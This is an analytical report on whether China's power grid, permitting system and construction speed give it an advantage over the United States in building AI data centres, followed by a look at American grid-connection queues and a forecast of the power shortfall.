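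China is still building coal plants. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that the world added nearly 100 GW of coal capacity in 2025, and that China and India built 95% of the new plants. This makes sense if the plants are there for windless evenings, when solar and wind produce little. Solar made up 31% of China's nameplate capacity at the end of December 2025 but supplied only about 5% of that month's output in Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026), against 68% for thermal plants, mostly coal. The output data leave out small producers, including many rooftop panels, so solar's true share was somewhat higher.

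### Testing two claims about spare capacity

Fishman's claim that China's reserve margin has never dipped below 80 to 100% is probably the most popular figure in this debate. Roytburg reports it without showing how it was calculated, but it can be checked against the CEC's forecast that China's peak demand in 2026 will be 1,570 to 1,630 GW. With a peak of 1,600 GW and the capacity of October 2026, the margin depends almost entirely on how one counts wind and solar.

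| Way of counting | Capacity | Reserve margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every plant at its full rating | 4,160 GW | 160% |
| No wind or solar, all else at its full rating | 2,120 GW | 33% |
| Wind at 10%, solar at zero, all else at 90% | 1,980 GW | 24% |

None of these gives 80 to 100%. That would require counting wind and solar at roughly 40 to 50% of their rating, two or three times their average output. Fishman may have had nameplate figures from earlier years in mind, when China had less solar. The claim is plausible as a historical minimum for nameplate capacity, but comparing it with the 15% on American grids is misleading, because American planners count wind and solar at a reduced value. By a similar method, China has about 24%, which is comfortable but far from double what it needs.

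China's recent experience is also consistent with a smaller margin of spare supply. The Star describes regional outages between 2020 and 2022, the first large ones in over a decade. Nameplate capacity includes coal plants and dams in full even when they have no coal or water. The CEC expected tight supply in parts of the southwest, centre and east in summer 2026, but thought imports from other provinces would cover most of the shortfall.

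Goldman Sachs has forecast that China will have roughly 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, according to Particle.news' *Cheap Power From China's Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race*. Bloomberg adds that this is more than three times the world's data-centre demand. Neither explains how the bank calculated the figure, but it can't have counted wind and solar at their full rated capacity, because spare capacity would then already be about 2,560 GW.

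In the last row of the table, firm capacity exceeds peak demand by about 380 GW, which is close to Goldman's number. The CEC expects the firm capacity added in 2026 to roughly match that year's growth in peak demand. If that continues, the gap will still be about 380 GW in 2030. Goldman's forecast is therefore believable as an estimate of firm capacity above the peak, but less so as an estimate of what data centres could use, because a grid must keep reserves for breakdowns and heatwaves. A 15% reserve would take up 240 GW, leaving about 140 GW.

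Even 140 GW is several times what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need in late 2027. American grids have less spare capacity. EconoTimes reports that PJM, the grid operator for a large region centred on Pennsylvania, fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement in its capacity auction for 2028–29. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by The Daily Star estimate that American data centres will be 44 GW short of power between 2025 and 2028, partly because new plants wait a long time to connect to the grid.

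The statistics show less clearly whether state planning produced China's margin. Fishman credits long-term planners who build before demand appears. But The Star cites an industry association's figures for 2000 to 2011, when Chinese electricity demand grew by 12.03% a year and capacity by 11.55%. The shortage peaked at 35 GW between 2003 and 2005, and China then sped up construction. In those years, at least, planners were catching up with demand. In *Powering China's data centres*, an article by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Flowers and Thompson put demand growth over the past two decades at 8% a year. That growth is enough to explain much of the construction by itself.

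### Where the spare power is

Chinese provinces schedule most of their power plants mainly for their own customers, and trade with one another on top of that. A national margin does not reflect this, because it is calculated as if any plant could serve any customer in the country. 丁 and colleagues report that 2,124 TWh crossed a provincial border in 2025. That is about a fifth of China's consumption, which Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) puts at 10,400 TWh. Less than half of the electricity traded between provinces went from one of the country's large grid regions to another. Five provinces each sent out more than 100 TWh net: Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan.

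Shanghai got nearly half of its electricity from elsewhere in 2025, so a new data centre there depends on distant power stations and the lines that connect them to the city. 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026), the city government's annual report on its power supply, records peak demand of 42.2 GW that summer, which included 27 consecutive hot days in August and September. The city's own plants produced at most 23.7 GW at any time that year.

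Anders Hove, a researcher at the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, told Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that most data centres are still in and around Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that "these places also face power supply difficulties". These cities have also restricted new data centres. This is hard to reconcile with Fishman's view, in Bloomberg, that connecting a data centre to the Chinese grid is "a non-issue". Hove and Fishman may be describing different places, and developers who build where officials want them probably do get connected without much trouble.

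The west has the opposite problem, a surplus of renewable power. Grid operators discarded 6.6% of China's solar output in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, according to The Daily Star. In Tibet they discarded 34% of solar output and 30% of wind. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) locates the largest computing clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with more likely to follow in Qinghai and Xinjiang. Grid operators discard a large share of renewable output in all four regions, so these locations fit Beijing's aim of having data centres absorb surplus renewable power, in some cases through direct connections to wind and solar farms.

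If operators discarded 6.6% of all wind and solar output over a full year, the loss would be about 165 TWh, not much less than Chinese data centres consume. But most surplus solar power comes around midday and data centres also run at night, so a site using this surplus would need batteries or another source of power. High curtailment is also a doubtful advantage, because it means that solar farms were built faster than the lines needed to carry their power.

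China is spending heavily on those lines. Grid investment rose 5.1% to 639.5 billion yuan in 2025, and spending on long-distance direct-current lines rose 25.7%, according to 丁 and colleagues. Morgan Stanley projects about $560 billion (about 3.9 trillion yuan) of grid spending through 2030, Particle.news reports. Repeating 2025 spending for five years would total 3.2 trillion yuan. Equipment is also easier to get in China, where Flowers and Thompson put the wait for a transformer at 48 weeks, compared with 143 weeks in the United States.

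Much of this comes from state direction, since two state-owned companies build most of the network. It probably also involves some waste, because planners have to guess where demand will be in ten years. The size of Chinese manufacturing explains the transformer figures at least as much as state direction does.

### The rising forecast of data-centre demand

In July 2025 Wood Mackenzie expected Chinese data centres to use 479 TWh in 2030. By September 2026 it had raised its forecast to 774 TWh, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). That would be 6% of China's electricity, three times the present share.

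The two forecasts imply similar consumption in 2025. The first assumed growth of about 17% a year, which implies a little under 220 TWh. The second has consumption nearly quadrupling, which implies about 200 TWh. Almost all of the difference between the forecasts therefore comes from the growth rate, which rose from about 17% to about 31% a year. The China Daily article attributes the boom to AI training, which makes data centres use more power, and inference, which runs around the clock.

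Recent data support a faster rate. Electricity use by "internet data services", an official category, rose by 44% in the first half of 2026, to 49.4 TWh. That is about 100 TWh a year, only half of Wood Mackenzie's starting point. The category may leave out many data centres, such as those banks or telecom companies run for themselves, or the starting point may be too high. Ye (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, found a similar spread in older estimates, with the International Energy Agency putting consumption at 100 TWh in 2024 and Goldman Sachs putting it at 200 TWh. Growth of 31% a year from 100 TWh would bring data centres' electricity use to about 390 TWh in 2030, half of the new forecast.

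Other forecasters expect data centres to use much less than 6% of Chinese electricity in 2030. BloombergNEF expects 2% and Bernstein 3%. Both forecasts are older than Wood Mackenzie's second one, and they look more likely to be wrong because recent growth has been so fast.

Even so, the higher forecast doesn't use up China's spare capacity. Data centres that consume 774 TWh a year at a constant rate draw 88 GW, about 65 GW more than in 2025. That increase would take up nearly half of the 140 GW of spare capacity, compared with about a fifth under the old forecast, which implied an increase of about 30 GW. The real share is probably lower, because forecasts of peak demand already allow for some new data centres.

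Data centres also compete for electricity with other growing uses. An increase from 200 to 774 TWh in five years is about 115 TWh a year, while total Chinese consumption has been growing by about 500 TWh a year. Gao Xing, a utilities analyst at China Securities, expects AI to add 50 to 100 TWh a year and calls fears of widespread shortages overblown, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. Industry may also leave more electricity for data centres, since the consultancy Rystad expects growth in industrial demand to slow from 5.4% to 3% a year, according to Energy Connects' *Rystad*. The United States has no comparable slack, and BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 38% of growth in electricity demand there between 2024 and 2030, against 6% in China.

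The forecasts are more worrying for some provinces. In the older, lower forecast, Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang accounted for 148 TWh in 2030, or a constant load of 17 GW. By comparison, all of Shanghai consumed 209 TWh in 2025. Wood Mackenzie now expects local grid limits to push some new sites out of the government's eight designated computing hubs and towards places with more wind and sun.

### What data centres pay

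Price comparisons usually use national averages. Wood Mackenzie put the average price for all customers in 2024 at about $100 per megawatt-hour in China and $150 in the United States, according to The Star. Bank of America analysts found that industrial customers' bills were 30% lower in China, The Daily Star reports. Few data centres pay the average, because they can choose a province with cheap power, buy on the wholesale market or negotiate a discount with a local government. The Wall Street Journal found that some Chinese data centres pay less than half of American rates, according to a summary by Particle.news.

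Guangdong, home to Tencent and many factories, gives some idea of what electricity costs on the coast. Buyers on the province's power market paid an average of 0.380 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2025 (about $54 per megawatt-hour) before grid charges, 14.2% less than in 2024, according to its power exchange (广东电力交易中心, 2026). A falling price is in some ways better evidence of ample supply than a reserve margin, because buyers and sellers have money at stake, but cheaper fuel can also lower prices.

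Subsidies lower the bill further for some sites. Those introduced in 2025 cover up to half the electricity bill of data centres that use Chinese chips. They matter less than they might appear to. Consider a hypothetical site with 1 GW of IT power that draws 1.25 GW in total, or about 11 TWh a year:

| Price | Yearly electricity bill |
| --- | --- |
| American average, $150 per MWh | $1.64 billion |
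| Chinese average, $100 per MWh | $1.10 billion |
| Chinese average with half the bill subsidised | $0.55 billion |

The gap between the first row and the last is about $1.1 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping such a site costs $38 billion, so five years of the cheapest power would save an amount equal to about 14% of the initial cost. That saving is useful, but it would matter little to a company that could not get good chips. The subsidy also goes to the sites that need it most, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation. Halving the price roughly offsets using twice as much. The subsidy looks more like a way to get Huawei's chips into use than a way to make Chinese AI cheap.

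### From the national grid to one data centre

These national figures don't show whether a particular data centre will have power when it needs it. That depends on the nearest substation, the transmission lines into the province and who else has requested the same capacity. A developer in Shanghai can face a shortage while Tibet discards a third of its solar power, but the national margin of spare supply combines the two. The Strategist criticises Musk's predictions on similar grounds, arguing that national electricity figures don't translate into regional supply or usable computing power.

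A site with plenty of cheap power may still contribute little to AI. Officials in Yanggao, a rural county in Shanxi, have put a giant data centre on a former pig farm. *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, an account of China's energy strategy, lists the site's advantages as wind and solar farms, a coal plant, a cold climate and a river for water. But according to a manager there, fewer than one in a thousand of the centre's chips can handle the calculations needed to train AI.

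## Permits, environmental rules and construction times in China

Even with cheap power nearby, the developer of a large Chinese data centre must register the project, acquire land, pass an energy review and usually an environmental assessment, and agree a grid connection before building. GDS, a US-listed Chinese data-centre company, describes most of these steps in its annual report for 2024.

### The approvals, step by step

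| Step | Who decides | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project filing | The province's filing authority | Probably little time, because most projects need only registration |
| Right to use land | Local land bureau, often after a tender, auction or public listing | Depends on whether anyone has to move first |
| Energy-conservation review | County, city, province or Beijing, depending on energy use | Up to 22 working days in Inner Mongolia, or 32 in complex cases |
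| Environmental assessment | Environmental authorities | Up to 60 days for a full report, 30 for a short form |
| Grid connection | State Grid or China Southern Power Grid | Varies by site |

GDS explains that for most investment projects, companies only have to register with a local authority, but projects that affect national security, strategic resources or the national distribution of major industries need approval.

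The state owns urban land, so developers buy the right to use it for a fixed term. The contract sets a date for starting construction. A developer who misses it by a year may owe a fee of up to 20% of the price, and one who misses it by two years can lose the land without compensation, unless officials caused the delay.

The energy review is more demanding, and no company may start construction without passing it. In Inner Mongolia, where several of China's largest AI sites stand, the regional government reviews any project that uses energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year (Inner Mongolia Development and Reform Commission, *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法*, 2025). Each tonne equals 8.14 megawatt-hours, so the threshold is a constant draw of only about 9 MW. The regional government therefore reviews practically every AI data centre, leaving small data centres to city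 and county governments.

In some sectors, projects that use energy equivalent to more than 500,000 tonnes of coal a year go to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning ministry. For this threshold, officials can count the coal needed to generate a project's electricity. At 0.3 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, the threshold is equivalent to a constant load of about 190 MW. The regional rules leave the list of sectors to Beijing, so they don't settle whether a 200 MW data centre would have to go to the NDRC.

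Inner Mongolian officials have three working days to point out missing documents. Outside experts then have seven to evaluate the project, and officials have 12 to decide, with another 10 in complex cases. The total is a little over a month, or about six weeks with the extension. Reviews may take longer because the count excludes time the developer spends correcting its report. A large project also needs a preliminary opinion from the city government, and the rules set no deadline for it.

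China's Environmental Impact Assessment Law gives officials up to 60 days to decide on a full report and 30 days for the shorter form used for projects with milder effects. Developers must consult the public only for the full report. A data centre's main direct source of air pollution is its backup generators, so most data centres can probably avoid the full report. Even if a developer applied for the energy review and the environmental assessment one after the other, the legal limits would total two to three and a half months.

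Developers in Shaanxi can prepare a site while the energy review is under way. The Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) states that levelling land, demolishing old buildings, laying temporary roads and connecting water and power for the works do not count as starting construction. Satellite images of bulldozers are therefore poor evidence that a project has its permits, or that its developer has started building without them.

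The grid connection is the least predictable step. State Grid and Southern Grid each have a monopoly in their own areas, and GDS says in its annual report that it has to coordinate extensively with them and pay for equipment, including some outside its own sites. It warns that it may be unable to serve customers on time if the grid companies cannot meet its needs. This is another reason to doubt that connections are as easy everywhere as Fishman suggests, though it doesn't show that long waits are common, because companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk in an annual report.

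### Whether environmental rules are looser

Looser energy-efficiency rules mostly do not explain China's construction speed, although people often attribute it to looser environmental rules in general. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity it uses divided by the electricity its computers use. A site with 100 MW of computers draws 150 MW at a PUE of 1.5 and 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2.

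The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a national plan from July 2024, set a ceiling of 1.25 for large new data centres by the end of 2025 and 1.2 for those in the designated computing hubs. The United States has no national ceiling of this kind. Several Chinese cities and provinces have added their own restrictions, many of which GDS lists:

| Place | Restriction | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
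| National computing hubs | Over 80% green power at new sites | 2024 |
| Beijing | No new internet data centres in two central districts, and few elsewhere | 2022 |
| Beijing | PUE ceilings for new sites from 1.3 for the smallest to 1.15 for those drawing more than about 11 MW | 2023 |
| Shanghai | Developers may lose their energy quota if a site is not operating within two years | 2022 |
| Shanghai | PUE of at most 1.25 at new sites | 2024 |
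| Guangdong | In principle, no new capacity in 2021–22 apart from small sites and reorganised existing ones; in 2023–25, new projects only if utilisation in the province reached 70% | 2021 |

Shanghai has also rationed new construction. In 2021, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offered support for a first batch of about 30,000 racks of 6 kW each (*关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知*, 2021). That is about 180 MW for a city of about 25 million people, less than the single campus at Ulanqab had by December 2025.

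These ceilings are strict for legal limits, but the most efficient data centres do much better. The most advanced facilities in the world have a PUE of 1.04 to 1.07, according to Industry Asia-Pacific's *Rystad Energy Forecasts Massive Growth for China Data Center Capacity*, so a site with a PUE of 1.2 uses three to five times as much electricity on cooling and other overheads as they do. The article nonetheless describes the ceilings as comparable to those facilities. Germany's requirement of 1.5 from 2027, which Ye contrasts with China's 1.25, applies to existing data centres. China's 2024 plan aimed for an average of just under 1.5 across all its data centres, so the two countries' goals for older sites are much closer than Ye's contrast suggests.

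VNET reports an average PUE of 1.24 at its established sites in 2025, down from 1.27 in 2024, so the ceilings seem achievable at commercial scale. Renewable sources supplied only 36% of its energy, well short of the 80% quota, but this doesn't show a breach because the quota covers only new sites in the hubs. The quota is also weaker than it sounds, because the national plan encourages operators to raise their renewable share by trading green power and certificates. A data centre could therefore count as green while coal plants supply much of its electricity. Ye puts coal's share of Chinese power at about 60%. China regulates the efficiency of data centres more strictly than the United States does, but it has not made their electricity clean.

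Water rules are also getting stricter. According to Ye, governments in Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu require data centres to use water more efficiently and are phasing out those that waste it. This matters most in Ningxia and Gansu, dry western regions where planners want more data centres to move.

Limits on total energy use may constrain developers more than efficiency rules do. Each province has annual targets for its energy consumption, in total and relative to its economic output. GDS warns that local governments may withhold power to meet these targets. The 2025 national rules on energy review also let the NDRC stop accepting applications from provinces that fall far behind on energy and carbon targets, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Even an efficient project in such a province could therefore wait indefinitely.

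The evidence on enforcement is thin. *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a handbook from China's industry ministry (MIIT), instructs inspectors to calculate each data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) from measurements. Companies inspect themselves first. In December 2025, Beijing's Development and Reform Commission checked online the energy reviews of at least two data-centre projects and found no violations. This may be because developers comply or because online checks miss many violations.

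In Inner Mongolia, companies that exceed their approved energy use by 10% are ordered to fix the problem, and those that build without approval can face closure. But the governments that enforce these rules also want the investment, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Outside experts have only seven working days to examine a project that uses as much power as a small city.

### Quick decisions and official discretion

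Officials can decide quickly even when the rules are strict. An official who has to reject any hub site with a PUE above 1.2 can approve a site at 1.19 within a month. American developers may face fewer efficiency requirements but wait longer, because more people can challenge or reopen a decision.

China's national plan directs local governments to apply the energy review strictly, but also to process it faster for AI computing centres in the state's national plans and to secure their power supply. It rules out large new data centres in cities where established ones have less than half their rack space in use, but only "in principle", a phrase that gives officials room to make exceptions. The same phrase qualified Guangdong's freeze and qualifies a 2023 rule against building large data centres outside the national hubs.

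This discretion is probably the clearest way state direction speeds up approvals. Officials can move a favoured project through a strict system without weakening the rules for everyone else. The discretion also adds risk for private developers. GDS warns that governments may give more of the energy quota to areas where it has no sites and withdraw land and tax benefits from areas where it has already invested.

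### Land clearance and local objections

The argument that China builds faster because people cannot easily object is stronger than the argument about lax rules. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports, from satellite images, that villages were demolished to make room for data centres at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Four buildings there have enough cooling for an estimated 286 MW of IT power. Three were running by November 2026, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to follow by December.

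The images show that officials were able to clear inhabited land, but not what the villagers received, whether they objected or how long negotiations took. Rural land in China generally belongs to village collectives. Local governments can expropriate it and then sell the right to use it, so a data-centre company may never have to negotiate with the residents.

Some sites do not require people to move. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Guian New Area in Guizhou, where Huawei and others have built data centres. A shopkeeper there remembered it as "a barren mountain" and welcomed the new business. The case shows that new data centres can bring local benefits, although someone who sells to data-centre workers is likely to be pleased.

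Projects also look faster than they were when officials assemble the land in advance. At Ulanqab, VNET began clearing the site in the same month as its signing ceremony with the city government, so the land was presumably already available. If the city spent years assembling it, a count that starts with the clearing leaves those years out. American counts that start at groundbreaking likewise leave out the time developers spend on land and permits, which can be long.

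### How long construction takes

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that China "routinely" delivers 100 MW data centres in under 12 months, partly because projects there face no power constraints, labour shortages or protests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the world's largest AI sites, many of them American, go from empty land to operation in under two years. The table adds Epoch AI's histories of two sites and the equipment times that Flowers and Thompson reported.

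| Project or equipment | China | United States | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW data centre | Under 12 months | No matching average | Everlyn and colleagues, September 2026 |
| AI site, from clearing or groundbreaking to operation | About 15 months (first building at Ulanqab) | Around 2 years (Abilene) | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Onshore wind farm, average development time | 2 years | 5 years | Flowers and Thompson, July 2025 |
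| Large solar farm | Half the American time | Twice the Chinese time | Flowers and Thompson, July 2025 |
| Transformer, from order to delivery | 48 weeks | 143 weeks on average | Flowers and Thompson, July 2025 |

The figure of 12 months is plausible but probably too short as a general rule. Everlyn and colleagues do not say whether they count from land clearing, foundations or a signed contract. A finished building also needs chips before it can operate as an AI data centre. The first building at Ulanqab took about 15 months including chip installation, although it probably had only about 55 MW of IT power, a quarter of the 221 MW that four buildings share. Later buildings there are taking longer.

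American firms can also build quickly at this size. xAI's project took 122 days, much less than the Chinese figure, though the company started with an existing factory building. The American sites in the table are mostly much larger than the Chinese ones, so the table doesn't show that China builds every data centre faster.

The equipment comparison is better evidence of an advantage because both waits are for the same type of product. An American developer waits on average 95 weeks longer for a transformer, which is more than the construction time of Ulanqab's first building. Even the Chinese wait of 48 weeks is nearly as long as a 12-month project, so Chinese developers must order transformers before construction starts or have them in stock. American firms can do the same, but they must commit much earlier. The figures are from July 2025, and waits can change quickly as factories expand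 and demand rises.

Faster wind and solar construction helps less directly, because a data centre on a grid with spare capacity can open before its new wind farm does. Shorter development times matter more for maintaining spare capacity as demand grows, and for sites that rely on their own renewable power.

### What explains the speed

Private firms seem to have developed much of the construction method. Everlyn and colleagues describe modular data centres as the standard approach in China. Builders make sections of the power and cooling systems in a factory and assemble them on site, so work on the building and its equipment can proceed at the same time. Tencent was already using its third generation of these designs in 2014, while American firms are only now adopting them at scale. Any advantage from the method is likely to be temporary because American firms can copy it.

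Experience with data centres is a weaker explanation. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the United States will have 56 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, compared with a little over 24 GW in China. American firms have built more, and the same article notes that they have specialised in very large campuses for years. China may still have an advantage in general construction, because crews that have been building power lines, factories and railways quickly can also build data centres. If labour shortages are delaying American projects, the supply of electricians could matter more than knowledge of data centres.

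The domestic equipment industry probably explains more of China's construction speed than state direction does. Short waits for transformers help both private and state-owned developers, whether or not a planner chose the project.

State-owned telecom carriers hold about a third of China's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so other companies have built or own most of it. VNET, a commercial operator, delivered a record 404 MW in 2025, equivalent to more than one 100 MW data centre per quarter. Fast construction therefore does not require a state-owned builder, but VNET still depends on local officials for land and energy approval and on state companies for grid connections.

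State direction seems to matter most before construction begins, when officials assemble land, allocate energy quotas and decide which applications to prioritise. Once a site has land, permits and power, standard designs and available equipment explain its construction speed better than state direction does. The advantage in land might last longer than the advantage in construction. The United States can adopt modular designs and build more transformer factories, but copying China's land clearance would require changes to property rights that many Americans would oppose.

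Deadlines may speed up construction too. In Inner Mongolia, a developer can lose its land or its energy approval if it doesn't start building within two years. In Shanghai, it can lose its energy quota if it isn't operating within two years. These rules discourage speculators from hoarding scarce land and power. They also give a developer with no customers a reason to build, because an empty building may be worth more than an expired permit. So some of China's fast construction may be a response to deadlines rather than to demand for computing.

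### Delays and missing projects

Reported construction times mostly come from projects that were completed. Suppose developers start ten data centres in the same month, six open after 11 months and four are still unfinished two years later. The average for completed sites would be 11 months, even though 40% had already taken more than twice as long. Recent building booms make the bias worse, because any project that began in late 2025 and opened by December 2026 must have taken about a year or less, and the slower ones are not yet in the average.

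China has far more planned capacity than operating capacity. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, found that projects in operation accounted for only 7.46% of planned investment in AI computing in Inner Mongolia. Many of the projects are new and may open on schedule, so this figure does not show how many have failed. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 GW of Chinese projects with expected dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Together these are about twice the existing capacity, so counting them as completed would greatly overstate China's speed.

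Satellite imagery from August 2026 showed one building in the south zone of the Horinger campus still under construction and another in the west zone not yet started, according to Epoch AI. The fourth AI building was complete but not yet operating in September. One report suggests that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI describes that second phase as unconfirmed.

The best-documented restrictions apply to whole groups of projects, as Guangdong's freeze did. Table.Media's *Data centers* (2025) reports that in July 2025 economic planners in Beijing wanted to limit new construction after local governments had licensed at least 7,000 data centres. Everlyn and colleagues track only a little over 1,000 facilities. Some of the remaining licences may cover small server rooms or parts of larger campuses, and developers may never have used some of them.

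A year later, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported rumours of new central guidance on which types of data centre local governments may build. If Beijing has to keep restraining local governments, its approval system hasn't stopped them from building more than it wants. Low-quality projects may also get through quickly. The Strategist links such speculative building to idle data centres.

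Chip policy can also disrupt construction. The law firm KWM's guide, *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, warns that export controls affect how quickly developers can build AI data centres in China. Chinese regulators have also told state-funded data centres that were less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*. These developers may have to redesign their power and cooling systems for different chips.

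Reports of specific projects that Chinese officials rejected are harder to find than these general restrictions. A rejected developer has little reason to publicise the decision and may want the same officials to approve its next application, while American opponents of a data centre often want as much publicity as possible. Comparing news reports of cancellations would therefore make China's approval process look smoother than it is.

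## Grid connections, local opposition and on-site power in the United States

American delays are easier to study than Chinese ones because counties, state agencies and utilities publish so many of their files. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis monitors thousands of official websites for signs that a data centre is in trouble. Public records also make alarming examples easy to collect, so the number of reported problems is a poor measure of how much computing power the United States has lost.

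### The connection queue

A company that wants to connect a large power plant or data centre to the grid has to apply to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers there study how the connection would change the flow of electricity and which lines or substations would need upgrades. The study is necessary because supply and demand have to match almost exactly at every moment, and a serious mismatch can black out a region. Gillett (2026) explains in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that utilities and grid operators handle applications in order of arrival, so a valuable project can get stuck behind a less important one. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

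Slow grid connections for power plants also delay the data centres that need their electricity. In *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, Mills (2026) puts the capacity of power plants and storage projects waiting to connect at about 2,600 GW, more than twice the capacity already on the grid. Many of these projects will probably never be built.

Data-centre developers lengthen the queue for grid connections by applying to several utilities at once, since they don't know which will offer power first. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains from an extra application but together the applications slow everyone down. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from applicants who did not control the land. By April 2026 large customers had asked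 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW as phantom data-centre demand.

Waits for a grid connection are longest where demand for sites is highest. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, CSIS reported waits of up to seven years in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the local utility quotes more than seven years for any site above 100 MW. Companies keep applying because the area has excellent fibre connections. The United States has almost no spare firm capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs another gigawatt of firm supply in the same planning region.

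Virginia could get more electricity from Pennsylvania if there were enough transmission lines. PJM, the regional grid operator, has approved several, but state siting and permitting rules have delayed many. One, the Piedmont project, faces political resistance in Maryland, where residents would live with the pylons while much of the benefit went to Virginia.

Developers can avoid the Virginia queue by building elsewhere, at least for training, which doesn't have to be near users. CSIS found them moving to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi, and to Texas, which connects new power plants quickly and manages congestion afterwards. But data centres face delays in Texas too. Pandey and colleagues found that ERCOT had approved only just over 1 GW of them in a year, and by June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues were reporting waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

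The Texas market shows that prices can coordinate construction without a planner. As solar farms multiplied between 2020 and 2025, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour, according to Works in Progress. That gave developers a reason to build batteries, which can store midday power for the evening. By January 2025, developers had applied to connect 165 GW of storage and 153 GW of solar in Texas.

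### Permits, equipment and utility rules

Slow equipment manufacturing often causes delays that appear to be the utility's fault. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then changes the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers in time. Utilities often require developers to post large deposits or agree to pay for power whether or not they use it, yet many utilities face no penalty for delivering late.

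Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* puts the wait for a large transformer at one to three years, while Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026) puts it at five years or more. The two estimates probably refer to different sizes of transformer and different buyers, since customers who pay early get earlier slots. One small component can also delay the whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted waits of three to five years for an insulating part inside large transformers.

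Inexperience causes shorter delays. The developer of a New Jersey site for Nebius, a cloud company, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer still. SemiAnalysis estimates that the work took 10 or 11 months. The project was still quick despite badly missing its schedule, since Everlyn and colleagues give a similar time for a Chinese data centre twice the size.

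Permitting was a much bigger obstacle for a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which Oracle plans to use for OpenAI's Stargate programme. The developers wanted to build two gas-fired power plants on the site and applied for permits that would keep each plant's nitrogen-oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for a "major source" of pollution. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 comments, they ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

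In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. But the fuel cells needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office had already refused it a route across state land, and staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The pipeline company missed the deadline for resolving the objection, so it could no longer use a faster procedure, and FERC opened a full review in May.

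Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Xinhua reports that Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice in September, warning that it would postpone payments if the site did not open on time in 2028.

Oracle could deal with the air permit by buying cleaner equipment, but it couldn't solve the pipeline problem with money. Four public bodies had a say over the project, and no single official could hurry them all, whereas a Chinese city government might have been able to.

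### SemiAnalysis' forecast of the shortfall

In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated how much of the coming demand the American grid could serve. Their method has three parts:

1. They forecast data-centre demand building by building and compare it with forecasts of chip supply. Annual additions rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030.
2. They track 40,000 generating units and estimate when new ones will open. They then convert nameplate into firm capacity using each plant's effective load-carrying capability (ELCC), the percentage of its rating that counts as firm. CSIS lists PJM's values as 95% for nuclear, 78% for gas and 13% for solar. On this basis the country is adding about 15 GW a year, rising to just over 20 GW by the end of the decade.
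3. They subtract peak demand and the required reserve from firm capacity in each region. A hypothetical grid with 120 GW of firm capacity, a 100 GW peak and a 15% reserve requirement has 5 GW left for new customers.

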